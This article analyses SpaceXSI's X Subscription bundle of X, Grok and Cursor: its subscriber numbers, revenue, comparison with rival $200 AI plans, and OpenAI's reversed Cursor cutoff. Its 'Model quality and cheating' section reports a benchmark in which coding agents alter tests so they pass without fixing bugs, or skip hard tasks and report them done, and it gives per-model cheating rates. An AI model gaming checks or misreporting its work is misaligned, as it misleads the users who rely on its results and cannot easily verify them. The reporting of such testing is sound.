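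The user figures come from the prospectus. SpaceX counts anyone with a registered account who used X or Grok at least once in the 30 days to March 31, on the web or in a mobile app. It uses sign-ins to avoid counting people who use both services twice, and it calls the total an estimate. The 117 million therefore includes people who asked Grok about a single post in March as well as people who use it all day.

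SpaceX also gives a larger figure of 1.3 billion accounts active over the previous twelve months. It acknowledges that these may include fake, spam and bot accounts, so the total is a poor guide to the number of potential customers.

*X Revenue* (2026), an analysis by the marketing agency Digital Applied, quotes a passage of the filing that gives a total of 6.3 million paid subscribers, with 4.4 million on X Premium and Premium+ and 1.9 million on the three SuperGrok plans. One person can hold both kinds of subscription, and SpaceX has not disclosed how many do, so the number of paying people is between 4.4 million and 6.3 million.

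The 1.9 million figure probably understates how many people pay for Grok. Premium+ came with full access to the chatbot on X, so someone who bought it mainly for Grok counts as an X subscriber. The cheapest Grok plan, SuperGrok Lite at $10 a month, had also been on sale for less than a week at the end of March. It is unclear whether the 4.4 million includes subscribers to the $3 Basic tier. The quoted passage mentions Premium and Premium+ but not Basic, whereas Digital Applied assumes that Basic subscribers make up much of the total.

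Few users pay, however the share is calculated. The 6.3 million subscriptions equal about 1.1% of monthly users. SuperGrok plans alone equal 1.6% of Grok users. Even if every X subscriber also used Grok and nobody paid twice, only 5.4% of Grok users would be paying.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 900 million weekly users. The subscribers equaled roughly 5.6% of weekly users and were about 26 times as numerous as SuperGrok subscribers a month later. Google's position is closer to SpaceXSI's, because it sells Gemini inside Google One, a plan that many people bought for file storage. Google One had 150 million subscribers in May 2025, but that count is weak evidence of how many of them wanted Gemini.

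Grok's use was growing quickly, however. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the number of people using its features rose 31%, from 89 million to 117 million, while the combined audience of X and Grok grew by only 6%. Some of the new users may have come through Grok's own website and apps, but the increase most likely came from existing X users who had started using the chatbot.

### Selling Grok through X since 2023

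xAI first used Grok as a reason to buy X's most expensive subscription. In December 2023 it opened the chatbot to American subscribers of Premium+, which then cost $16 a month, and in March 2024 X extended access to the $8 Premium tier. In December 2024, X let everyone use Grok free, with a limit of about ten questions every two hours. From then on, a subscription bought more usage and better models, and people who only had an occasional question no longer needed one.

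Free access let people try Grok before paying, but it is unclear whether it raised or lowered the number of subscribers. Within three months, xAI had begun selling SuperGrok separately and X had raised the price of Premium+ by more than 80%. Either change could have affected subscriber numbers as much as free access did.

The total is far below what Musk expected when he was buying Twitter in 2022. His pitch to investors reportedly projected 69 million paying subscribers by 2025 and 159 million by 2028. The 4.4 million subscribers in March 2026 were 6.4% of the 2025 projection, and adding every Grok subscriber raises that only to 9%. The pitch predates ChatGPT and was for a subscription to a social network, so the shortfall mainly shows that few people will pay for a checkmark and fewer advertisements. But by March 2026 X had included Grok in its paid tiers for more than two years, and that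 did not come close to making up the difference.

Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions still increased by $365 million in 2025, while X's advertising revenue fell by about $100 million, according to Digital Applied. At list prices, 4.4 million subscribers at $8 a month and 1.9 million at $30 would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. The true figure could be lower because of discounts and SuperGrok Lite, or higher because some people pay $40 for Premium+ or up to $300 for SuperGrok Heavy.

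### Whom X can reach

SpaceXSI can promote its products on X every day without paying another company. In its prospectus, SpaceX calls the network a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. People can try Grok inside an app they already use, and X can offer them an upgrade just after they reach the free limit, when they are most likely to want one.

This promotion is cheap but not always free, because X could sell some of the space to advertisers. X's advertising revenue was $538 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). If SpaceXSI used 5% of the space X sells to advertisers for a year, X would give up about $108 million. SpaceXSI would need roughly 300,000 new Premium subscribers for a full year to earn that back, not counting computing costs. If it used only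 space that X could not have sold, the promotion would cost almost nothing.

X also supplies Grok with live data. Access to recent posts helps Grok answer questions about news, sport or share prices, and SpaceX says this keeps the chatbot's answers current. Rivals without the same access would find that hard to copy. The posts are much less useful to Cursor, since an agent repairing a payment page needs the customer's code, the documentation and the test results.

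Cursor is also harder to sell to X's users because most people do not program. If 1% of the monthly users write code, that is 5.5 million people, a large group for a specialist tool. But many of them will have heard of Cursor already, since it had more than 3 million users in India alone before the joint plan went on sale. X can remind them that Cursor exists, but Anthropic's Claude Code overtook Cursor in revenue without a social network to promote it. Programmers will probably choose a coding tool by how well its agents work.

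Large companies, which provide about 60% of Cursor's revenue by Sacra's estimate, are harder to reach. They test software and check security before they buy, and an employee who sees an advertisement on X can at most suggest a trial. Some may also hesitate to buy a business tool sold under the X name. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI investment boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI, according to EconoTimes. Many X users work in such businesses, but few decide what software their employers buy.

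Grok Bot may suit this audience better than Cursor does. A shop owner or freelance writer on X might want to hand invoices and marketing to the agent, and it requires no programming. Because it is available from the $30 tier up, it gives people who do not code a reason to pay more than $8.

### What upgrades would earn

Suppose that 5% of X's 4.4 million subscribers moved from the $8 Premium plan to the new $30 Premium:

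220,000 subscribers × $22 more a month × 12 months = about $58 million a year

The 5% is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that everyone who upgrades was paying $8, pays the full monthly price and stays for a year. If they had all been on the $3 Basic tier, the gain would be about $71 million.

SpaceXSI also stands to lose revenue from existing customers who switch to the new plan because it is cheaper, which economists call cannibalisation. SpaceXSI advertises the plan as costing roughly what a comparable plan for one of the products used to cost, so almost anyone who paid for two or more can save money by switching.

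| The customer had | And moves to | Change in monthly revenue | $8-to-$30 upgrades needed to offset the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Premium, $8 | Premium, $30 | +$22 | – |
| Cursor Pro, $20 | Premium, $30 | +$10 | – |
| X Premium, $8 | Plus, $8 | $0 | – |
| SuperGrok Lite, $10 | Plus, $8 | −$2 | 0.1 |
| X Premium+, $40 | Premium, $30 | −$10 | 0.5 |
| SuperGrok and Cursor Pro, $50 | Premium, $30 | −$20 | 0.9 |
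| SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, $90 | Premium, $30 | −$60 | 2.7 |
| SuperGrok Heavy, $300 | Ultra, $200 | −$100 | 4.5 |

Each customer who goes from paying $90 for separate plans to paying $30 cancels the gain from about 2.7 upgrades. About 81,000 such customers would cancel the entire $58 million. There are probably far fewer, given how much the old plans overlapped.

Premium+ subscribers are a more realistic worry, because by switching they get more while paying less. If 484,000 of them switched, SpaceXSI would lose as much as it gained from the 220,000 upgrades. That would be 11% of X's paying subscribers, but SpaceX has not said how many are on Premium+. Some will keep the old plan because they never look at their billing settings.

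Moving subscribers from X Premium to Plus brings in no extra revenue but can cost SpaceXSI money, because it has to serve the added AI usage. If the other 95% of X's subscribers all moved, and their extra usage cost an average of $1.16 a month each, that cost would use up the $58 million. Many would never open Cursor, which would keep the average down.

Lost advertising revenue matters less. At the third-quarter rate, X earns about 33 cents a month in advertising from the average user, assuming the audience has not changed much since March. A subscriber who posts and reads all day is worth more to advertisers, but even at ten times the average, removing all ads for that subscriber would cost X $3.30 a month, well below the $22 from an upgrade.

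SpaceXSI may profit most from moving Cursor Pro subscribers to the new plan, since it would collect $10 more from each one and stop paying for their Claude allowance. But these subscribers are also among the people least likely to want it.

The possible gain from X, $58 million, is small compared with Cursor's existing business. It is 2.2% of Cursor's annualised revenue on the lower estimate of $2.6 billion, and 1.5% on the higher estimate of $4 billion. To add 10% to the lower estimate, SpaceXSI would need nearly a million upgrades, or 22% of X's subscribers. Individuals and small teams account for about $1 billion of the lower estimate. If dropping the Claude allowance and the stand-alone editor plan cost SpaceXSI 6% of that $1 billion, it would lose more than it gained from the upgrades.

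A much larger gain would have to come from people who don't pay, who made up at least 110 million of Grok's monthly users in March. If 1% of them bought Plus, SpaceXSI would earn about $106 million a year, or close to $400 million if they bought Premium instead. The history of X's subscriptions gives little reason to expect a rush of buyers, although X had never before offered this much AI for $8.

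### What the third-quarter results show

SpaceX published its third-quarter results on October 20, eight days after the plan's launch. The results cover the period to September 30, so they cannot show the plan's effect, but they show how SpaceX's AI segment, now called Super Intelligence, makes its money.

Revenue was $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier and above the $6.47 billion forecast that Gerut cites. Advertising brought in $538 million. The other $7.02 billion falls under "solutions and infrastructure", which combines computing leases, Cursor and subscriptions. EconoTimes gives no separate amount for any of them.

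The second quarter provides a baseline for estimating the split. Newly signed cloud agreements supplied $1.6 billion of that quarter's $2.56 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Everything else, including X's advertising and all subscriptions, came to about $960 million. A single customer accounted for 19.5% of the roughly $7.8 billion that SpaceX's three segments took in that quarter. That is roughly $1.5 billion, nearly as much as the new cloud agreements brought in. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes this customer to be Anthropic.

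SpaceX owned Cursor for the last 48 days of the third quarter. At annual revenue of $2.6 billion to $4 billion, Cursor would have added between $340 million and $530 million in that time, or 5% to 7% of the segment's revenue. If advertising, subscriptions and other revenue had stayed at their second-quarter level, computing leases would account for the remaining $6.1 billion to $6.3 billion, a little over 80%. The leases' share is probably somewhat lower, since advertising and Grok may have grown. Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* estimates that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google are worth roughly $26 billion a year, or $6.5 billion a quarter, although SpaceX may not have been collecting the full rate yet.

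Investors read the results the same way. Will Rhind, whose firm sells a fund that magnifies daily moves in SpaceX's shares, told Rogers (2026, *SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*) that computing contracts drove the growth. Andrew Chanin, who runs a company with a space fund, listed vertical integration and strong demand for computing among the themes of the earnings call, but not consumer subscriptions. SpaceX also named greater adoption of Grok as one cause of the growth, but that could mean adoption by subscribers, business customers or developers who pay for each request.

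The leases may even be evidence against Grok. Cory Johnson, chief market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, argued in August that SpaceX has computing capacity to rent out because Grok has not impressed in a competitive market, as Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) reports. Another possible explanation is that SpaceX built more capacity than any one chatbot could use, and Grok's user numbers were rising at the time of the prospectus. Either way, rent from Anthropic shows that other companies want SpaceX's processors, not that people on X want to pay for Grok.

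The fourth quarter will be the first to include the plan, with 81 days of sales, but the effect may be hard to see from revenue alone. An extra $58 million a year is $14.5 million a quarter, or 0.2% of what solutions and infrastructure earned in the third quarter, and a single new computing contract could hide it. Subscriber numbers for each tier would be more useful, especially if SpaceX also disclosed how many Premium customers came from X and how many of them use Cursor.

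## The $200 plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

SpaceXSI's Ultra tier costs $200 a month, the same as the plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to heavy AI users. Those plans are also bundles. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro includes chat, image creation, long research reports and the coding agent Codex. Anthropic's plan is narrower and covers the Claude chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office tasks.

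Google's bundle is the largest. Google lists at least 18 benefits for Google AI Ultra subscribers, including film-making and music tools, two coding products called Antigravity and Jules, ad-free YouTube, and 20 or 30 terabytes of storage. Subscribers can share the plan with up to five other people. It also includes $40 a month in credits for Google's cloud services and a home-camera plan that Google values at $20. The rest of the bundle effectively costs $140, but only for a subscriber who would have bought the credits and the camera plan anyway.

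Only SpaceXSI includes the paid features of a social network. It also offers an editor that runs competitors' models, but OpenAI has withdrawn from Cursor, and subscribers pay extra to use the remaining competitors' models. The editor is a smaller advantage over Google than over OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google's own editor, Antigravity, offered Claude models alongside Gemini when it launched in 2025.

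| | X Subscription Ultra | ChatGPT Pro 200 | Claude Ultra | Google AI Ultra 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | Cursor | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity, Jules |
| Main models | Grok 4.7, Composer 2.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Claude models, including Fable | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Usage limit | Weekly pool, 50 times Plus | Weekly allowance, size unpublished | Weekly allowance, plus a five-hour cap on some newer accounts | "Highest" limits, set product by product |
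| What shares the limit | Chat, media, Grok Bot and coding | Chat and coding from December, except the fastest chat mode | Chat and coding | Separate limits for many products |
| Notable extras | Grok Bot, X's paid features | Office and background agents, shared team documents | Cowork | YouTube Premium, storage, home and health services, cloud credits |

### OpenAI's cancelled cut

OpenAI nearly halved what its $200 plan includes. On September 29, 2026, it announced that from October 30 the plan, called Pro 200, would include half as much use of Codex and of Work, its agent for office tasks, at the same price. *A new renaissance of creativity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a $500 plan with a faster mode on the same day.

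An earlier version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributed the smaller allowance to "our increasingly efficient models". If a new model needs half as many tokens for a job, half the allowance covers the same work. But TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), a collection of forum posts about AI subscriptions, quotes a subscriber who called the change "a price increase in disguise".

OpenAI gave way a month later. On October 29, Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI product executive, announced that the company was doubling the limits on all its Pro plans, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. However, people who already had Pro 200 in September kept the same allowance, and only newer subscribers on the reduced allowance got twice as much, according to the current version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The limits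 on Pro 100 and Pro 500 did double. Pro 100 therefore became a better deal compared with Pro 200, which still costs twice as much.

Two further changes followed within weeks. On November 25, OpenAI told subscribers by email that some Codex requests to its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, had used less of their allowance than intended. OpenAI corrected the error, so the same work now uses more of the allowance. Gupta (2026) noted in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave neither the size of the error nor the plans it affected. A British subscriber who had just paid £500 for a Pro plan expected to get much less use from it.

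The second change makes ChatGPT more like The X Subscription. From December, chat and coding draw on one allowance, measured in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reported that some Pro subscribers were already on the new system in late November. Instant chat, the fastest mode, does not count toward the allowance, so someone who spends the week coding can still ask a quick question. A question to Grok uses a little of SpaceXSI's pool.

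### Weekly limits and shorter ones

Pro allowances refill weekly. The $20 ChatGPT Plus plan also limits use in each five-hour period, which stops a subscriber from using most of a week's allowance in one afternoon. Constantin reported that OpenAI has promised not to bring that limit back on Pro 200.

OpenAI occasionally gives subscribers a free usage reset that they can save for later. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* explains that using one restores the full weekly allowance on a Pro plan, so a subscriber with a deadline can use nearly two weeks' allowance in one week. The company also sells immediate resets to selected subscribers. It does not guarantee either kind, so neither is a good reason to choose the plan.

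Anthropic renamed its plans at the end of October. Max 5x, at $100 a month, became Max, and Max 20x, at $200, became Ultra. Prices and weekly allowances stayed the same, but verified Ultra subscribers no longer have a five-hour cap, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Newer accounts can still have the cap. Removing it may matter more to a developer who works in long sessions than a larger weekly allowance would.

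The old names came from the five-hour cap. In late 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* promised 20 times as much use per session as the $20 Pro plan, or at least 900 short messages every five hours. Martinez's *Claude Max Plan* points out that this did not mean 20 times as much use overall, because a separate weekly limit applied. Without the session cap, a verified subscriber has only the weekly limit, and the number 20 is a poor guide to its size.

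Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025 because a few people were running Claude Code around the clock. One user on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the models, according to the announcement (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. SpaceXSI's Ultra appeals to the same kind of customer but has had a weekly limit from the start.

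Anthropic has also limited access to its best models. When it added Fable 5 to the Max plans in July 2026, subscribers could spend only about half of their normal limits on it, according to *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026). People on the $20 Pro plan had to buy credits to use it, though Anthropic gave them $100 worth at first. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and the terms for that model may differ.

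Google describes its limits mostly in words rather than numbers. Its plan page lists "higher" limits for the coding agent in Antigravity on the smaller version of Ultra (5x) and the "highest" limits on the 20x version. Subscribers who need more can buy AI credits.

### Why "50 times Plus" says so little

SpaceXSI's 50 looks much larger than the 20 in Anthropic's old plan name, but SpaceXSI is multiplying the allowance of an $8 plan and Anthropic that of a $20 plan. Ultra gives twice as much usage per dollar as Plus, and Anthropic's $200 plan had the same advantage over its $20 one:

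20 ÷ ($200 ÷ $20) = 2

However, Anthropic's multiple applied only to the five-hour session. To find out which $200 plan includes more, a buyer would also need to know how the $8 plan's allowance compares with Claude Pro's. If the $8 plan includes 40% as much as Claude Pro, the $200 plans are equal, and if it includes 20% as much, Claude's is twice as large. SpaceXSI has not published the figure needed for this comparison.

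A figure in tokens would help only partly, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Messages are an even less precise unit. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, reports that ChatGPT Plus includes between 15 and 160 messages to GPT-6.1 Sol every five hours. The range is wide because one message may ask to change a button and another to build a new payment system.

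The only available measurement of Grok usage implied that Plus allows about 360 million tokens a month, which would make Ultra's allowance about 18 billion. Even at Grok 4.7's lowest price, which is for rereading cached text, 18 billion tokens would cost about $9,000 without a subscription. The measurement may be far too high. If it is roughly right, SpaceXSI must either be able to serve Grok for a tiny fraction of its list price or expect Ultra subscribers to leave most of their allowance unused.

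Complaints from subscribers are easier to find than measurements. TokenPlans quotes a customer on Cursor's old $200 plan who used about 21% of a month's allowance on "exactly one small task" with Claude Opus 5.5. If he had the usual $400 allowance for third-party models, the task cost about $84 at list prices. The site warns that its quotes come from the loudest customers and are not a survey, but it found users of several products complaining that an allowance in dollars disappears quickly when spent on the most expensive models.

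### What the same job costs without an allowance

List prices make it possible to compare the models without knowing the size of any allowance. The freelance developer's large rewrite, for example, cost $12 with Grok 4.7, $4.25 with Composer 2.5 and $22 with Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI prices Codex in credits, which Morph values at 4 cents each. At OpenAI's latest rates, the rewrite would take 250 credits ($10) with GPT-6.2 Sol and 1,000 credits ($40) with the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Grok is slightly more expensive than Sol for this job, and the gap grows if the agent rereads more, since rereading a million tokens costs 50 cents with Grok and 10 cents with Sol. Composer is much cheaper than all three.

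These figures assume that every model needs the same number of tokens. If Astra finished the rewrite in a quarter of the tokens, it would cost no more than Sol.

The rewrite is also a very large job. OpenAI's rate card for business customers estimates that a typical Codex task with GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs the same as its successor, uses 2 to 15 credits, or 8 to 60 cents. It puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer a month. An average developer who paid for each request would spend no more than the price of Pro 200, and often less. Pro 200 saves money mainly for people who use Codex more than average or who also want the rest of ChatGPT.

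The X Subscription quickly becomes expensive for someone who prefers Claude. Suppose the freelance developer keeps the $30 Premium plan and buys credit for Claude. Four rewrites a month bring her bill to $118, more than Anthropic's $100 plan, and eight bring it to $206, more than Claude Ultra. She would do better to subscribe to Claude directly, as long as its weekly allowance covers the work.

She could do that without giving up Cursor. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands, so she can use it alongside any editor. She could keep Cursor on the free tier and pay only Anthropic.

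Other subscriptions also work outside their makers' apps, within limits. People can use ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams, and OpenAI sells extra usage for its tools inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In a forum for Hermes, an agent program from another company, users recommended running Hermes on a ChatGPT plan because OpenAI subsidises the usage heavily. One user there warned that Google would close the account of anyone who tried this with its $20 plan. TokenPlans, which quotes both, advises people to read the provider's terms first.

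### Model quality and cheating

The allowance is worth less if the work needs redoing. The newest Grok model in The X Subscription is Grok 4.7, but the benchmark results compare Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 with competitors' older models. They do not show how Grok 4.7 compares with the models in competitors' current $200 plans.

The security start-up Gray Swan has tested how often current models cheat when they work as agents, which ordinary benchmarks can miss. A coding agent might, for example, change a test so that it passes without fixing the bug. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of all.

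Grok's rate was about 12 times Claude's and more than 60 times that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates in test scenarios can differ from those in daily work, so the result does not mean that Grok cheats on half of all ordinary jobs. The differences between models are more informative than the percentages and too large to dismiss as chance, although other scenarios might narrow them.

A developer can catch some cheating by reading the changes and running tests that the agent cannot edit, but that takes time. Doing the rewrite with Grok from her allowance saves her the $22 that Claude would cost, but if her time is worth $60 an hour, 22 minutes of extra checking cancels the saving. The problem is worse for someone who runs ten agents at once, as Ultra's large allowance encourages, because nobody can check ten agents' work closely.

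People who do not program may have more trouble checking an agent's work. An accountant who asks an agent to match invoices with payments may not notice that it skipped the difficult ones and reported the job as finished. Grok Bot does this kind of work on its own in the user's accounts. SpaceXSI did not say at launch which models Grok Bot uses, but Gray Swan's result for Grok 4.7 is still a reason to start with tasks whose results are easy to check.

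Buyers should also check that a plan includes the model they have read about. Google offers Gemini 4 Argon for coding in Antigravity, so the result for Neon is only a rough guide to what a developer on that plan would get. A Claude subscriber who reaches the separate limit on Fable has to switch to another Claude model, which may behave differently.

### The $20 to $30 plans

Most individuals will never consider spending $200 a month. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro each cost $20 a month, as did Google AI Pro at its 2025 launch. SpaceXSI's closest equivalent, Premium, costs $30.

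ChatGPT Plus includes Codex, and Claude Pro includes Claude Code and Cowork. Both plans have five-hour and weekly limits, so they suit people who code for an hour or two at a time better than those who keep agents running all day. OpenAI doubled the Pro 100 allowance but left the Plus allowance unchanged, so Plus subscribers who often reach their limits now have more reason to upgrade.

Google's cheaper plan includes 5 terabytes of storage, a version of YouTube with few ads and 30 days of home camera history. Its limits for the coding agent are only "entry" level, so it is a weaker choice for a programmer. It may be the cheapest way to get a good chatbot for a family running out of photo storage.

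For its extra $10, Premium includes Grok Bot, cloud coding agents and a mostly ad-free X. It has no five-hour cap, so a subscriber can use the whole week's pool in a day. But its allowance doesn't cover other companies' best coding models, whereas the $20 plans from OpenAI and Anthropic include at least some use of their own.

People who want both a checkmark on X and a competitor's coding agent can buy SpaceXSI's $8 Plus tier and a $20 subscription to ChatGPT or Claude for a total of $28, $2 less than Premium. They would give up Grok Bot, cloud agents in Cursor and three quarters of Premium's Grok usage. That seems a good trade for a programmer who posts on X and codes mostly with Claude.

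OpenAI also has an $8 plan, Go, which includes a monthly Codex allowance. SpaceXSI's Plus tier costs the same and adds the X features, so it is the better buy for someone who posts often on X. Someone who never uses X would be paying partly for features they do not want.

### Which plan suits which user

SpaceXSI's Ultra makes most sense for a developer who runs several agents all week, is satisfied with Grok or Composer, and has good automatic tests to catch bad work. Heavy users of Grok's video tools who publish on X could also get their money's worth, because they would use both the large pool and the creator features. The annual price of $2,000 is $400 less than a year of ChatGPT Pro 200, which OpenAI sells only by the month. But paying for a year in advance is a risk, because SpaceXSI could change its allowance. Within two months, OpenAI announced a cut, cancelled it and then corrected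 its usage count.

ChatGPT Pro is the better choice for anyone who wants to leave an agent working alone, because GPT-6.2 Astra has a low cheating rate. Pro 100 is the better first choice for most people, since its allowance has doubled. Subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get less for their money, because OpenAI's September launch of dots, its background agents, excluded them.

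Someone who already pays for Claude in Cursor should move that spending to Anthropic once it regularly exceeds the price of a Claude plan. The $200 plan is worth considering only for someone who uses up the $100 plan's allowance most weeks. A new customer should first check whether the five-hour cap will apply.

Google AI Ultra is hard to justify for coding alone because Google does not publish how much its coding agent can do. The plan suits a household that would otherwise pay for YouTube, storage and home cameras, or a filmmaker who needs the highest limits on Google's video tools. Someone who wants only one or two of those services can usually buy them separately for much less than $200.

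## OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor and the question of lock-in

On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the editor. It proposed a cutoff date of November 12, postponed the cutoff that day, and dropped the plan on December 2. OpenAI's existing models therefore remained available in Cursor, which SpaceXSI had renamed Grok Build two days earlier. But for three months, developers who relied on those models had to consider how easily they could switch to another product. Buyers of The X Subscription face the same question. Customers are locked in if they stay with a supplier they would otherwise drop because leaving would take too much money or time, or mean losing too much functionality.

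### From the cutoff to a new agreement

OpenAI said it was leaving Cursor because it did not trust SpaceX. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives two reasons for this distrust: X broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the network, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Cursor made the risk of distillation a more pressing worry because OpenAI's models continually answer developers there, and SpaceX had told investors that it expected Cursor's data to improve Grok.

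The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but said it would not supply future models in the meantime. It said it had a particular responsibility to keep Astra, its next model, within its terms.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, because its coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive weapon. Both motives may have played a part, but the later agreement fits OpenAI's stated reason somewhat better, because OpenAI returned after securing more protection for its models' output, even though Codex and Cursor remained competitors.

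Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who is now a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter, according to a news report carried by Euronext. He also put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, which many people on X found hard to believe. Even if the figure is right, it may understate what developers would have lost, because some may save OpenAI's models for their hardest problems. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* reported that Musk wrote "I couldn't care less". Cursor had an alternative in Grok 4.5, which it already included, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

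Within hours, by contrast, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic stood to gain customers from OpenAI's departure, and it also rents data centre capacity from SpaceX. But in 2025, according to Channel Insider, Anthropic itself sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, another AI code editor, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company.

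Google's models have stayed available too. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) lists models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), among the choices in SpaceXSI's terminal coding tool. That tool was called Grok Build before the editor took over that name.

On November 12, the planned cutoff date, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On December 2 it announced an agreement that brings the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, to the editor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement also strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its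 Models* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, confirms the reversal. For developers who stayed with Cursor, the main practical loss was probably a wait for OpenAI's newest models.

### What a cutoff would have cost subscribers

The cutoff would have ended only the arrangement in which customers pay Cursor and Cursor pays OpenAI. Developers could still have connected an API key, a code that lets Cursor send requests through their own OpenAI accounts, and paid OpenAI for each token. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* therefore reassured readers that they would not suddenly lose OpenAI's models in Cursor.

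Customers' losses would have depended on their plan. Those on Cursor's old plans would have lost the most, because they could no longer have spent their included third-party allowance on OpenAI's models. Premium subscribers to The X Subscription already pay list price for those models, so buying them directly from OpenAI would have cost about the same. Subscribers on the Plus plan would have lost almost nothing, because they can't choose third-party models or connect accounts they hold with the models' makers.

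By removing the third-party allowance, SpaceXSI made its new plan less dependent on competitors but gave up part of what set Cursor apart. Developers chose the editor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). The menu still offers that choice, but pricing now favors Grok. A subscriber with usage left in the pool pays nothing extra for Grok but pays for every request to Claude.

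Some developers expected this. After the April announcement, patrickauld, in *xAI Cursor*, told readers to learn Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, a free coding agent, or expect to be limited to Composer and Grok. Cursor has not limited users to those models, and it now offers more of OpenAI's models than it did in August. The prediction was closer to right on price, since the flat fee covers little besides SpaceXSI's own models.

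Others see mainly a good offer. tbreak called price Grok's selling point, noting that Grok cost less than half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. That advantage has since disappeared for some work. The freelance developer's large rewrite, for example, costs slightly less with the newer GPT-6.2 Sol than with Grok 4.7. The argument that the offer is good value now depends more on the included allowance.

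Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* argues for the merger on the grounds that Cursor no longer has to buy computing power from companies that are trying to undercut it. That argument does not depend on one month's prices. Customers benefit if SpaceXSI passes on the savings, as it partly did by doubling coding usage on comparable plans. They would be less protected against later price increases if they could not easily leave.

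### How much each part of the plan holds customers back

Switching pays when the savings exceed the cost of moving:

monthly saving × months of use > switching cost

If the freelance developer buys credit for four Claude rewrites a month on top of Premium, she would save $18 a month by moving to Anthropic's $100 plan. If moving takes her three hours, at $60 an hour, she needs ten months to recover the $180. With eight rewrites a month, she would save $106 a month and recover the $180 in less than two months, provided the $100 plan covers them all. The separate charge for Claude is therefore a poor way to lock in the customers who like Claude most, because it pushes them away, although it does steer people who are content with either model towards Grok.

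A project's code is a set of ordinary files that open in any editor, and moving them takes minutes. Cursor's editor may not be hard to replace either. In the April Hacker News thread *SpaceX says it has agreement to acquire Cursor for $60B*, the commenter rob74 wrote that Cursor was not even a particularly good editor compared with those from JetBrains.

Coding agents have also become more alike. *Grok Build Goes Open Source* (2026) describes how the terminal version of Grok Build borrowed many of its basic tools for reading, searching and editing files from Codex and OpenCode. Willison found the same tools in the published code. He thought the agent might switch between them when it detects a competitor's settings, but was not sure.

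SpaceXSI now uses these similarities to attract customers. According to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the terminal tool can import settings from Claude Code and continue old sessions from both Claude Code and Codex. This makes switching to SpaceXSI easier but doesn't help customers leave. A developer who wants to take months of agent conversations elsewhere needs a competitor to build a similar importer. Without one, she keeps the code but loses the discussion of why an agent made each change, which can matter in a large project.

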